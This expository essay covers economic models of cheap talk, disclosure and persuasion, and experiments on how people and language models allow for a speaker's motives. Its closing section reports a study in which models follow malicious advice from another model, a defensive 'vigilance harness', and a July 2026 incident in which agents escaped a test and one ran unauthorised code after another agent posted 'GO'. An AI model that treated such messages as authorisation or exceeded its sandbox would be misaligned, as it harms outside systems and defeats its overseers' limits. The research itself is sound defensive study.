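Economists call statements cheap talk if they cost nothing to make and the listener can't check them. Cheap talk can still be honest when the speaker has nothing to gain from misleading the listener. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) give an example that resembles Sabien's stag hunt. Each villager has a private cost of hunting, which may be slightly more than 1, and gains 1 only if everyone hunts. If the villagers can't talk, nobody hunts in equilibrium, because each doubts that all the others will. If they can first announce "yes" or "no", they can agree to hunt only when everyone says "yes". A villager whose cost is above 1 gains nothing by falsely saying "yes", so the announcements are true.

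Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests partly conflict. Suppose a car needs work costing between nothing and £1,000, with every amount equally likely. In thousands of pounds, this is a number from 0 to 1. A mechanic knows the number, and the owner decides how much to spend. The owner wants to spend exactly what the car needs, while the mechanic wants the owner to spend 0.1 (£100) more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between what the owner spends and what that person wants the owner to spend.

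The mechanic can't credibly give an exact figure. If the owner believed every figure, the mechanic would add £100. If the owner allowed for this by subtracting £100, the mechanic would add £200, and so on.

But the mechanic can credibly say something vaguer. Suppose the mechanic says "a little" when the car needs less than some amount *s*, and "a lot" when it needs more. An owner who hears "a little" should spend the average of that range, *s*/2. An owner who hears "a lot" should spend (1 + *s*)/2. For the mechanic to be willing to switch messages at *s*, a mechanic whose car needs exactly *s* must find the two responses equally good. The mechanic's ideal, *s* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

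*s* + 0.1 = ½ × [*s*/2 + (1 + *s*)/2] = ¼ + *s*/2

This gives *s* = 0.3, so "a little" means less than £300 and leads the owner to spend £150, while "a lot" means more than £300 and leads the owner to spend £650. If the car needs £200 of work, the mechanic would like the owner to spend £300. Because £300 is closer to £150 than to £650, the mechanic truthfully says "a little". Exaggerating would make the owner overspend by more than the mechanic wants.

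The mechanic can't use three messages. The same reasoning shows that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 wide. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three messages, and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. For a bias of *b*, the split between two messages comes at 0.5 − 2*b*, which reaches zero when *b* is 0.25. A mechanic with that much bias or more would always say "a lot", so the owner would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under much more general assumptions, the sender in equilibrium still in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in.

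The mechanic also suffers from not being believed. The table shows the average loss for each of them with a bias of 0.1.

| What the owner learns | Owner's average loss | Mechanic's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact amount | 0 | 0.010 |
| "A little" or "a lot" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |

Before seeing the car, the mechanic would gladly give up the chance to exaggerate if they could convince the owner that they had.

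A car seller usually has a more extreme bias than this mechanic. The seller wants the buyer to think as well of the car as possible, whatever its condition. If one statement got a higher price than another, every seller would make it, and buyers would learn nothing from it.

Even when interests are close, cheap talk may convey nothing, because there is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. The sender's choice of words doesn't matter as long as both sides understand them the same way; Dean points out that the messages could be the names of football teams.

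An unreliable channel can help a sender and receiver communicate. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which the sender's carrier pigeon arrives only half the time, and the sender releases it in only one of two possible situations. A receiver who sees no pigeon can't tell whether it got lost or never left, so the receiver reacts less strongly to silence. This makes communication possible, which it wouldn't be with a reliable messenger. Blume and colleagues prove that in Crawford and Sobel's standard example, a small chance of garbling can leave both sender and receiver better off for almost any level of bias.

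In laboratory tests, Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders' messages were consistently more informative about the truth than the theory predicts in equilibrium. Senders did pass on less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', and average earnings were close to the predicted ones. But a receiver who assumed that every sender was as calculating as the theory supposes would have ignored some useful information.

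### When the source can stay silent but can't lie

Much persuasion uses statements that the receiver can check. In this case, called verifiable disclosure, the sender may withhold information but can't state anything false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of verifiable disclosure to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. They showed that under certain conditions the receiver learns everything the sender knows, even if the sender has a strong motive to reveal only the good news.

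Suppose an inspector grades cars from 1 to 5, with every grade equally common. Each seller has a certificate of the car's grade, which they can show or hide but can't forge. The seller wants the buyer's estimate of the grade to be as high as possible. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would assume an average grade of 3, so sellers of 4s and 5s would do better to show theirs. The hidden grades would then be 1s, 2s and 3s, which average 2, so sellers of 3s would show their certificates too. That leaves 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so sellers of 2s would also show theirs. Only the 1s are left, and a buyer who assumes that a silent seller's car is a 1 will be right.

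Economists call this process unravelling. It works even though the seller's interests conflict with the buyer's far more than the mechanic's did with the owner's. The buyer can draw a firm conclusion from the seller's silence because the seller would have shown any better grade.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) state that for a single interested source to reveal what it knows, the receiver must reason strategically and be well informed about the relevant facts and about what the source wants. They also ask when competition between sources can make up for a receiver who lacks this knowledge. Knowing the relevant facts means knowing what the source could have disclosed. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a salesman with a chart showing that one model of furnace has a lower total cost over its lifetime. The buyer can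 notice that the salesman hasn't mentioned breakdowns, and draw a conclusion from the omission, only if she knows that furnaces also differ in how often they break down.

Unravelling also depends on the sender being known to have the information. Suppose one seller in five never had the car inspected and can't prove it. Those sellers have to stay silent, and their cars have an average grade of 3. If buyers assumed that silence meant a 1, they would be too pessimistic about these cars. In equilibrium, sellers of 1s and 2s hide their certificates among the sellers who have none. Out of 100 sellers, 20 have no certificate, 16 are hiding a 1 and 16 are hiding a 2, so the average grade of a silent seller's car is

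(20 × 3 + 16 × 1 + 16 × 2) ÷ 52 ≈ 2.1

A seller with a 2 does slightly better by hiding it, while a seller with a 3 still does better by showing it. Sellers who really don't know their grade lose out, because buyers value their cars at 2.1 when the average is 3. If only one seller in twenty had no certificate, sellers of 2s would show theirs, but sellers of 1s would still hide theirs, and buyers would estimate their cars at about 1.4.

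In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (2016), Hummel, Morgan and Stocken prove that when the sender's knowledge is private in this way, the receiver never learns everything in equilibrium. They open with the example of Alberto Gonzales, the US Attorney General, who told a Senate hearing in 2007 that he couldn't recall 64 times in four hours. The senators had to judge both what had happened and whether he remembered it. They say his motives remain unclear.

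They also show that the argument works only if there is a worst case. If a company won't say how much it owes, and there is no limit to what it might owe, investors have no worst figure to assume. Whatever figure they assume, some companies with larger debts will prefer to stay silent.

A sender can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. If a seller truthfully says that nobody has inspected the gearbox, the buyer should ask how easily the seller could have had it inspected. Skipping a cheap inspection is more suspicious than skipping an expensive one.

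### Do people treat silence as bad news?

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a test of unravelling with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard. In each of 45 rounds, a computer anonymously paired a sender with a receiver and drew a number from 1 to 5 for each pair. Only the sender saw the number, and could either report it truthfully or leave the message blank. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher. Everyone knew this, and receivers knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report.

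Some people kept the same role throughout, while others changed roles at random. One group got feedback after every round, including the actual number. The table gives the results next to the theory's predictions.

| | Theory | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 5 | 100% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 96% |
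| Senders who reported a 3 | 100% | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 100% | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 1 | Any | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Average unreported number | 1 to 1 (only 1s hidden) | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 1 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unravelling mostly worked for the high numbers but stopped at 2. Receivers who got no feedback guessed about half a point too high when the sender was silent. Senders therefore benefited from hiding a 2, because receivers responded to silence with an average guess above 2. Senders understood this, and when the experimenters asked them at the end what receivers had guessed after silence, their answers were close to the real average.

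Receivers understood senders less well. In the groups without feedback, they thought senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, but the true figure was over 42%. Even after switching roles, people who had hidden low numbers themselves gave too much credit to others who did the same. Multiplying the stakes by ten left receivers' percentage losses about the same.

Feedback after every round did help. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who got it guessed an average of 1.50 after silence, close to the true average of 1.46, while guesses without feedback were still 0.4 to 0.6 too high. The feedback had to be about the receiver's own guesses. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some people how often senders in their session had reported each number, and this made no significant difference to their guesses.

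Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure works best for things that buyers use often and can judge quickly, such as whether a cereal is crunchy. People seldom buy cars, and may never find out what a seller kept quiet about. The laboratory test was also easy, since receivers knew exactly what the sender wanted, knew and could have said. The mistake also appears outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that films that studios keep from critics until they open tend to be worse, but that audiences don't fully allow for this.

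Assuming the worst, as in the theory, would also have been wrong for these receivers. The hidden numbers averaged about 1.7, so a guess of 1 would have been further off than their actual guesses, which were too high. If all receivers had guessed 1, senders would have learned to report their 2s, but one receiver couldn't cause that alone. A listener should treat silence as bad news, but how bad depends on what silent sources are hiding.

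### Committing to a test in advance

A sender may also be able to choose how to gather evidence before knowing what it will show. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and will convict anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the results in full, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

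With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions for the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. For every 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
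| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |

A result that points to guilt has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (3/7), or 7/3. This raises the odds of guilt from 3:7 to 1:1, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that only 30% are guilty.

The judge's probabilities are all correct. A defendant is 50% likely to be guilty after one result and certainly innocent after the other, and these beliefs average out to the original figure: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Under Bayes' rule, the receiver's beliefs always average out this way when the receiver knows the reporting rule, so the prosecutor can't raise the judge's average suspicion. But the prosecutor can choose how to distribute it among defendants. Any suspicion above 50% for those convicted, or above zero for those acquitted, is suspicion the prosecutor could have used to convict someone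 else.

The investigation gives the judge true information but doesn't increase the number of correct verdicts. Acquitting everyone would have been right for 70 defendants out of 100. With the investigation, the judge is still right about 70, correctly convicting 30 and correctly acquitting 40. A source can therefore benefit greatly without helping the receiver at all, even when the receiver is perfectly rational and has beliefs that are accurate on average.

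All of this depends on the prosecutor's commitment. Without it, the prosecutor would want to report evidence of guilt against everyone once the results were in, and a judge who suspected this would ignore the report. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) argues that full commitment matches how the real institutions work in most applications of the theory. That is plausible where rules fix a procedure in advance and someone enforces them, but much less so for a car seller who chooses a mechanic and can throw the report away.

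### When the commitment can fail

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender whose commitment to a reporting method holds only some of the time. In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and asks the central bank to report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 units if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, nothing if it is at least 75% sure the economy is bad, and 1 unit otherwise. Everyone knows what method the bank is supposed to use, but the leader may secretly be able to dictate the report.

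If the bank always resists pressure, the leader does best with a vague report. The bank reports "good" in 75% of good economies and 25% of bad ones. The firm invests 2 after "good" and 1 after "bad", an average of 1.5. Without a report, it would have invested 1. As with the judge, the report doesn't help the firm, whose average profit is 1/4 with or without it.

Now suppose the bank resists pressure only two times in three, and the rest of the time the leader makes it report "good". The firm would no longer make a large investment based on the vague report, so the leader asks the bank for a fully accurate one. The firm then hears "good" whenever the economy is good, and a third of the time when it is bad. A good economy is therefore exactly 75% likely after a "good" report, and the firm invests 2. After a "bad" report it invests nothing. The average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's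 average profit rises to 1/3, because the weaker bank has to publish more bad news for anyone to believe its good news.

If the bank becomes even slightly weaker than this, a "good" report can no longer make the firm 75% sure, even if the bank's own method is perfect. The leader then does best by revealing nothing, so investment falls to 1 and the firm's profit falls back to 1/4. A small loss of independence can therefore make a source much less informative. In an earlier draft, Lipnowski and colleagues (2019) also analysed a sender trying to persuade a large audience. They found that such a sender most wants its institution to resist pressure when the news is bad, because an institution's good news is believable if it never suppresses bad news.

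A sender might honestly report the results of a test but choose the test in secret. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives an example in which a claim has a 25% chance of being true, and the sender gains most if the receiver becomes at least 80% sure of it. If the receiver could see which test the sender ran, the sender would choose one whose good result made the claim 80% likely. But if the receiver sees only a certificate proving that the claim is at least 50% likely, the sender would secretly run an easier test that earns the certificate more often. The receiver should therefore take the certificate to mean that the claim is only 50% likely.

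The sender in this example would be better off if a stricter certificate were also available, one that proved the claim at least 90% likely and so was harder to earn but much more persuasive. Escudé also finds that the receiver learns most when the sender can prove good news only if it is certain, because the sender then has a reason to find out the whole truth. But a sender known to have had the means to prove good news will find it harder to convince anyone that it doesn't know.

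### What the receiver has to know

In these models, the receiver knows a lot. The judge knows how many defendants are guilty, the buyer knows what grades are possible, and both know what the other side wants. Even the share of defendants who are guilty can be hard to learn from experience. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts when at least 50% sure of guilt, as before, the share who are guilty could be as low as 20%, if half of those convicted and everyone acquitted are innocent. It could also be almost 70%, if everyone convicted is guilty and the judge was nearly 50% sure that each acquitted defendant was guilty.

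Not knowing the sender's aims does more damage, because unravelling depends on knowing what the sender would most want to hide. Suppose the person holding the certificate for a car is equally likely to want a high estimate or a low one, perhaps because some secretly work for a rival seller. Someone who wants a high estimate will show a 4 or a 5 and hide a 1 or a 2, and someone who wants a low estimate will do the opposite. The hidden grades average 3, so a buyer who isn't shown the certificate should assume a 3, and neither kind of sender has any reason to reveal more.

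With cheap talk, uncertainty about the sender's aims can make some statements more believable than others. Blume and colleagues describe work by Morgan and Stocken on a version of Crawford and Sobel's model in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is biased. In some equilibria, an unbiased sender can reveal the true number exactly if it is low, which would be impossible if the sender were known to be biased.

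A simpler case shows why low reports can be more credible. Suppose a buyer takes a car to a mechanic, and 80% of such cars have a sound gearbox. Half of mechanics are honest, and the other half always recommend a new gearbox because they want the work. If the mechanic says the gearbox is fine, the buyer can be certain it is, because only an honest mechanic would say so. If the mechanic recommends a new one, the probability that the gearbox is faulty rises only from 20% to 33%. The buyer can therefore give more weight to a statement against the mechanic's suspected interest, even without knowing which kind of mechanic this is.

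The buyer does need to consider every interest the mechanic might have. Suppose one mechanic in ten is secretly taking money from the seller to pass every car, and the rest are still evenly split between honest and greedy. "Fine" now has a likelihood ratio of 5.5, and the gearbox is 96% likely to be sound. A buyer who had considered only greedy mechanics would still be certain that it was sound, so a corrupt mechanic would benefit from appearing to have no reason to say "fine".

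## How well do people and language models allow for a speaker's motives?

In economists' models, a listener knows what the speaker wants and works out exactly how that affects what the speaker says. Real listeners are much better at recognizing what a speaker wants than at working out its effects. They sensibly discount advice when they know the adviser earns a commission, but they are poor at noticing when a speaker misleads them by choosing which true statements to make. Language models also do well on simple questions about motives, but recent ones still follow bad advice while carrying out a task.

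### Epistemic vigilance

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues introduced the term epistemic vigilance in 2010 for the checks people make before accepting what someone tells them. People check whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already believe. Without such checks, speakers would exploit listeners so often that listening would stop being worthwhile. A vigilant car buyer will still accept a sound argument from a good mechanic, so vigilance is different from distrust.

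Mercier has since argued that people are much less gullible than is often said, and that psychologists study mistakes because they are more interesting than ordinary good judgement. Several findings support him. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) cites research in which patients became more sceptical of medical advice after learning that drug companies pay doctors. Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, describes four large experiments in which people found true messages more persuasive than false ones and were more likely to share them. Mercier's view is also consistent with evidence that people are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, because they can check a claim against what they know without judging how the speaker behaves.

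Other findings show where this checking fails. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which false claims influenced opinions no more than true but one-sided ones. A speaker can therefore mislead people just as well with facts that would pass any check. Listeners who look only for an intention to deceive will also miss speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. A study that Dolan (2026) describes in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* found that people were more likely to believe false information from such speakers than from liars.

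Vigilance may also work better for a community than for one person on one occasion. *How online misinformation works* (2025) argues that people miss many lies and mistakes but collectively detect a good proportion of them in the long run, which damages the reputations of those responsible. Eventual detection doesn't help a buyer who has to decide about a car today. Speakers can also reduce the risk to their reputations by wording things so that they can later deny having meant them.

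### A model of a suspicious listener

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012, puts Grice's account of conversation into mathematical form. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who only rules out situations in which a statement would be false. The speaker tends to choose the statement that would make this listener most confident of the truth. The real listener assumes the speaker chose this way and uses Bayes' rule to work out which situation probably led to the statement.

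In this model the speaker only wants to inform. Barnett and colleagues give the speaker a preferred conclusion as well, so that in situation *w* the chance of choosing a statement *u* is proportional to

[P(*w* | *u*) × P(*w\** | *u*)^β]^α

This uses the same score as before, where *w\** is the speaker's preferred conclusion and β is the weight on persuasion. The new number, α, measures how consistently the speaker picks the best statement.

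Suppose fewer than half, exactly half or more than half of the patients in a drug trial improved, with each result equally likely. A speaker who knows the result can say "Some patients improved", which is true in every case, or "Most improved" or "Most did not improve" when that is true. If fewer than half improved, the literal listener would give that result a probability of 1 after hearing "Most did not improve" and 1/3 after "Some patients improved". With α set to 1, an informative speaker is therefore three times as likely to say "Most did not improve", and says "Some patients improved" 25% of the time.

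Now suppose the drug's maker pays the speaker to convince people that most patients improved, and β is also 1. This speaker never says "Most did not improve", because it would rule out that conclusion. If most patients did improve, "Most improved" has a weight of 1 × 1 and "Some patients improved" has a weight of 1/3 × 1/3, so the speaker chooses the vaguer statement only 10% of the time.

Patrick Shafto and colleagues built a similar model of teaching, which Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023) set out in *Inferring the truth from deception*. The chance that the speaker gives a particular true clue is proportional to P(the truth | the clue)^α. The speaker is a helpful teacher if α is positive, picks clues at random if α is zero, and is a deceiver if α is negative. The deceiver prefers clues that make the truth look less likely, and wants the learner to be wrong but has no particular false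 conclusion in mind. The table shows what a listener should conclude when each kind of speaker says "Some patients improved", taking α as −1 for the deceiver and using the literal listener's probabilities throughout.

| Speaker's aim | Chance of saying it if fewer than half / half / more than half improved | Listener's probability for fewer than half / half / more than half |
|---|---|---|
| To inform | 25% / 100% / 25% | 17% / 67% / 17% |
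| To convince people that most improved | 100% / 100% / 10% | 48% / 48% / 5% |
| To keep people from the truth | 75% / 100% / 75% | 30% / 40% / 30% |

A car seller is usually more like the second speaker than the third. The seller will state the truth plainly when it suits them, whereas Shafto's deceiver tries to hide it even then.

Listeners often don't know which kind of speaker they have. They can then work out the facts and the speaker's bias together:

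P(facts, bias | statement) ∝ P(statement | facts, bias) × P(facts) × P(bias)

If the speaker is equally likely to be the informative one or the paid one, hearing "Some patients improved" lowers the probability that most improved from 33% to 10% and raises the probability that the speaker is paid from 50% to 58%. If the listener already knew that fewer than half had improved, the probability that the speaker is paid would rise to 80%, because the informative speaker would probably have said "Most did not improve", which the paid speaker never says.

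In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) simulated how listeners learn from speakers with different motives. Listeners who assumed every speaker wanted to inform them learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily misled by others. Those who allowed for bias took longer but recovered the facts more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade.

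### When a weak argument backfires

The weak evidence effect is psychologists' name for what happens when a weak argument for a claim makes a listener believe the claim less. Barnett and colleagues tested for it with their game of hidden sticks. The 723 participants first said which stick they expected each contestant to show. They then acted as the judge, and some saw a contestant reveal a stick that was only an inch past the 5-inch midpoint in that contestant's favor.

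About two-thirds of the participants had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing a weak stick, these people averaged 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral, so the stick had moved them away from the contestant's side. The rest averaged 50.1, so the stick seems to have had no effect on their average judgment.

A simpler explanation is that people expect evidence to reach a certain strength and count anything weaker against the claim, without thinking about the speaker. That account doesn't explain why the effect depended on what people expected contestants to do. Barnett and colleagues' model does explain this, and it fitted the answers best, though its lead over the simpler account was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. All participants also answered the question about contestants' strategies first, which may have made them think about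 motives more than they otherwise would have.

Some speakers anticipate suspicion. When asked how they would choose a stick, a few participants said they would avoid the longest one to seem less obvious or to gain trust. Perfors, Navarro and Shafto argue in *Stronger evidence isn't always better* that what speakers say depends partly on what listeners will infer about them. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a speaker who wants to look unbiased may hold back the best argument. A listener who hears a middling argument from such a speaker shouldn't conclude that the speaker had no better one.

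### Advice from people with something to gain

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* applies the same approach to recommendations. The speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

λ × the listener's reward + (1 − λ) × the speaker's own reward

λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A speaker with a large bonus at stake might recommend a credit card whether or not it is good, so the listener can explain the recommendation by the bonus as well as by the card's quality.

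The table shows this for a choice between two cards that are equally likely to be the better one. The figures are invented, and the bonus is worth as much to the speaker as the better card is to the listener.

| Speaker | Probability that the recommended card is better, with no bonus | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.1) | 60% | 51% |
| Friend (λ = 0.5) | 88% | 66% |
| Partner (λ = 0.9) | 97% | 96% |

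The bonus barely changes how useful the partner's advice is, because the partner would seldom recommend a bad card for money. It makes the friend's advice much less useful. The stranger's advice was of little use even without the bonus.

In the first of two experiments, 626 people in the United States read about recommendations for credit cards, houses and medicines. In the credit card case, the recommendation came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would get a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how far they agreed that the card was much better for them than other cards. They trusted advice more when they thought the adviser was benevolent and less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when the adviser cared about them. In each of the three settings, average ratings across the 16 combinations correlated with the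 model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99.

A rule that subtracts the adviser's incentive from their benevolence explained about as much of the variation in individual answers as the model did, 32% in each case, so these results don't show that people were doing anything as elaborate as the model. The second experiment therefore used cases where the model and the rule predict different answers. In these cases, which 555 people read, adviser and listener gained together, for example by splitting a referral bonus equally. Larger bonuses now made people trust the advice more, as the model predicted. The model's correlations with the average ratings were about 0.96 in all three settings, while the subtraction rule's were negative.

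This is good evidence that people think about what an incentive means rather than just react to the word "commission". But the participants knew exactly who was advising them, how much that person stood to gain and whether they themselves would share in the gain. The researchers excluded 83 people from the second experiment who didn't understand that the rewards were linked. They also fitted several of the model's parameters to the participants' answers, and the cards and houses weren't real. The experiments show that people adjust in the right direction when they are told the motives, but can't show whether they adjust by the right amount.

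*Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* describes an experiment in which advice could be dishonest. Two people answered the same questions online, and after a first attempt the second player saw either the first player's advice or the first player's actual answer. A competitive incentive encouraged dishonest advice and reduced the influence of other people's information. In most experiments of this kind, people give others' answers too little weight, and the study suggests that wariness about motives may be part of the reason.

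### Misleading clues that are true

A buyer can know that a seller wants to mislead and still not know how to interpret what the seller says. Alister and colleagues tested this with Shafto's rectangle game. A provider reveals points inside or outside a rectangle hidden on a 10-by-10 grid, and a learner has to guess the rectangle.

A helpful provider would mark the corners, so the learner should draw the smallest rectangle that fits the points. A deceiver who thinks the learner is trusting would choose points that make that rectangle wrong. A learner who knows this should draw a larger one. A deceiver who knows the learner is suspicious should choose points that reveal as little as possible.

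In the first experiment, 798 people played with one of four providers: a helpful one, one who labelled random points, and two who couldn't lie but earned more the further off the learner's guess was. One of these two believed the learner trusted them, and the other knew the learner didn't. Half the participants read a story explaining their provider's situation, while the others had only the clues. In the rounds the researchers compared, everyone saw the same points, so any difference in the guesses had to come from what participants believed about the provider.

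The differences were small. More than 80% of the people who had read that their provider was working against them said so at the end. Yet the rectangles the group drew as guesses were, on average, the sort that would suit a helpful provider.

The second experiment, with another 804 people, showed learners the true rectangle after every other round. This helped, and people with unhelpful providers drew larger rectangles. But they answered as if the clues were random, and many said they hadn't known how to interpret the clues and had guessed.

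Without the story, people hardly ever noticed the deceiver who relied on their trust. Only 5% in the first experiment and 3% in the second described this provider as misleading or uninformative. Guessing at random among the four possible answers would have produced one of those two half the time. People recognised the helpful provider from the clues alone much more often, 46% of the time without feedback and 76% with it.

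In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (2026), Alister, Ransom and Perfors describe a helpful bias, in which people assumed that a provider meant to help unless they got explicit feedback. Even then, they adjusted less than a Bayesian would. They also had trouble with clues chosen at random, especially if they had been providers themselves. Mercier could reply that people have no everyday experience of learning about rectangles from strangers. But listeners in the game know more about the provider than a buyer usually knows about a clever seller, because they are told that the provider can't lie and, in the story groups, what the provider wants.

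### Deceit or honest mistake?

When a report is doubtful, the listener has to decide whether its source was lying or just wrong. In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) gave 180 people in the UK a case where the probability of each can be calculated exactly. Police are holding a man who has a 10% chance of being the mob's hitman. Two inspectors investigate him separately, and each is right 95% of the time if honest. But there is a 10% chance that both work for the mob, in which case they know the truth and always say the opposite.

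Suppose both inspectors say that he is the hitman. There are three ways this could happen:

- he is the hitman and they are honest: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95² ≈ 0.081
- he isn't, and two honest inspectors are both wrong: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 0.002
- he isn't, and they are lying: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The probability that they work for the mob is therefore 0.09 ÷ 0.173, or 52%. If both say he isn't the hitman, the same calculation gives about 1%, because an honest inspector would say that about most suspects. If they contradict each other, they can't be working for the mob, since two people who know the truth and always lie would agree.

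The participants had all this information but used little of it. When both inspectors said that the man wasn't the hitman, only 10% of participants realised that this made deception less likely, though guessing among the three possible answers (more likely, less likely or no change) would have been right a third of the time. Their estimates of deception rose when they should have fallen. When both inspectors said that he was the hitman, the estimates rose too little. Pilditch and colleagues call this neglect of base rates, meaning that people didn't consider how likely an honest source was to say the same thing. When the inspectors contradicted each other, participants still put the chance of deception at 25% on average.

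Participants did better once they had reports from people independent of the inspectors. A forensic expert and then an eyewitness said whether the man was the hitman. After the expert's report, between 56% and 77% of the participants in each group correctly said whether deception had become more or less likely. Their numerical estimates were still mostly inaccurate, but they understood that a source is less likely to be deceiving them when an independent witness supports it.

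An independent report can greatly change the probability that the inspectors are lying. Suppose both inspectors say the man is the hitman. If an independent expert who is right 95% of the time agrees, that probability falls from 52% to about 6%. If the expert disagrees, it rises to about 93%.

Someone who always lies is unusually easy to deal with once exposed, because the listener can believe the opposite. In practice, a corrupt inspector would mostly tell the truth to keep a reputation for accuracy. Pilditch and colleagues left this out, so the real problem is harder than the one their participants got wrong.

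### Language models as listeners

Language models read advertisements, reviews and messages on behalf of their users, so they also need to allow for a source's motives. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take account of a source's intentions and incentives. The models did so about as well as possible in controlled tests, but less well with more realistic material such as online advertising.

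A model can also let the source matter where it shouldn't. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports 2,976 ratings of short policy arguments attributed to different organisations. One OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, gave a national security argument an average of 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. The model rated a civil rights argument about the same under either name, which suggests that it wasn't simply favouring one organisation, since that would have shifted the ratings of both arguments.

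Loi thinks the models sometimes judge whether the organisation would really have made the argument, and that this judgement affects how strong they rate the argument. The source matters when a listener has to take someone's word for a fact, but an unexpected source doesn't weaken an argument whose reasoning is fully stated.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on three kinds of task. The models had to find a safe download among websites that included real malware, choose the best deal from online listings that included a real scam, or pick the one code change out of four that fixed a security flaw. At each step, another model offered a suggestion. This adviser had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

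On average, the models succeeded 71% of the time without advice, 91% with good advice and 31% with malicious advice. Models' success without advice wasn't significantly related to their success with malicious advice, so being good at a task gave little protection. There were only 24 tasks, but all six models did much worse when the adviser was trying to mislead them.

The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The researchers conclude that the models can evaluate advice but trust it without doing so.

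They describe a similar lapse in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. In its written reasoning, one agent had ruled out harming systems outside the test. Another agent then posted "GO" and an invented six-minute deadline on a shared message board. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a warning in the instructions that the advice might be manipulative. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, has the model choose an action without seeing the advice and separately rate the action the adviser recommends. A program uses the ratings to update an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, which starts at 0.5. When the two actions differ, the program follows the adviser only if this estimate is higher than the model's own success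 rate. The table gives average success rates, calculated from the changes the researchers report.

| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the models did about as well with each adviser as with none. This follows from the formula, which estimates the adviser's usefulness as 0.5 + 0.25*v*² after one favourable rating *v*. A model that succeeds 71% of the time alone would therefore follow its first piece of advice only if it rated the suggested action above about 0.9. The harness protects models mostly by having them ignore advice, which is safe but gives up nearly all the benefit of a good adviser.

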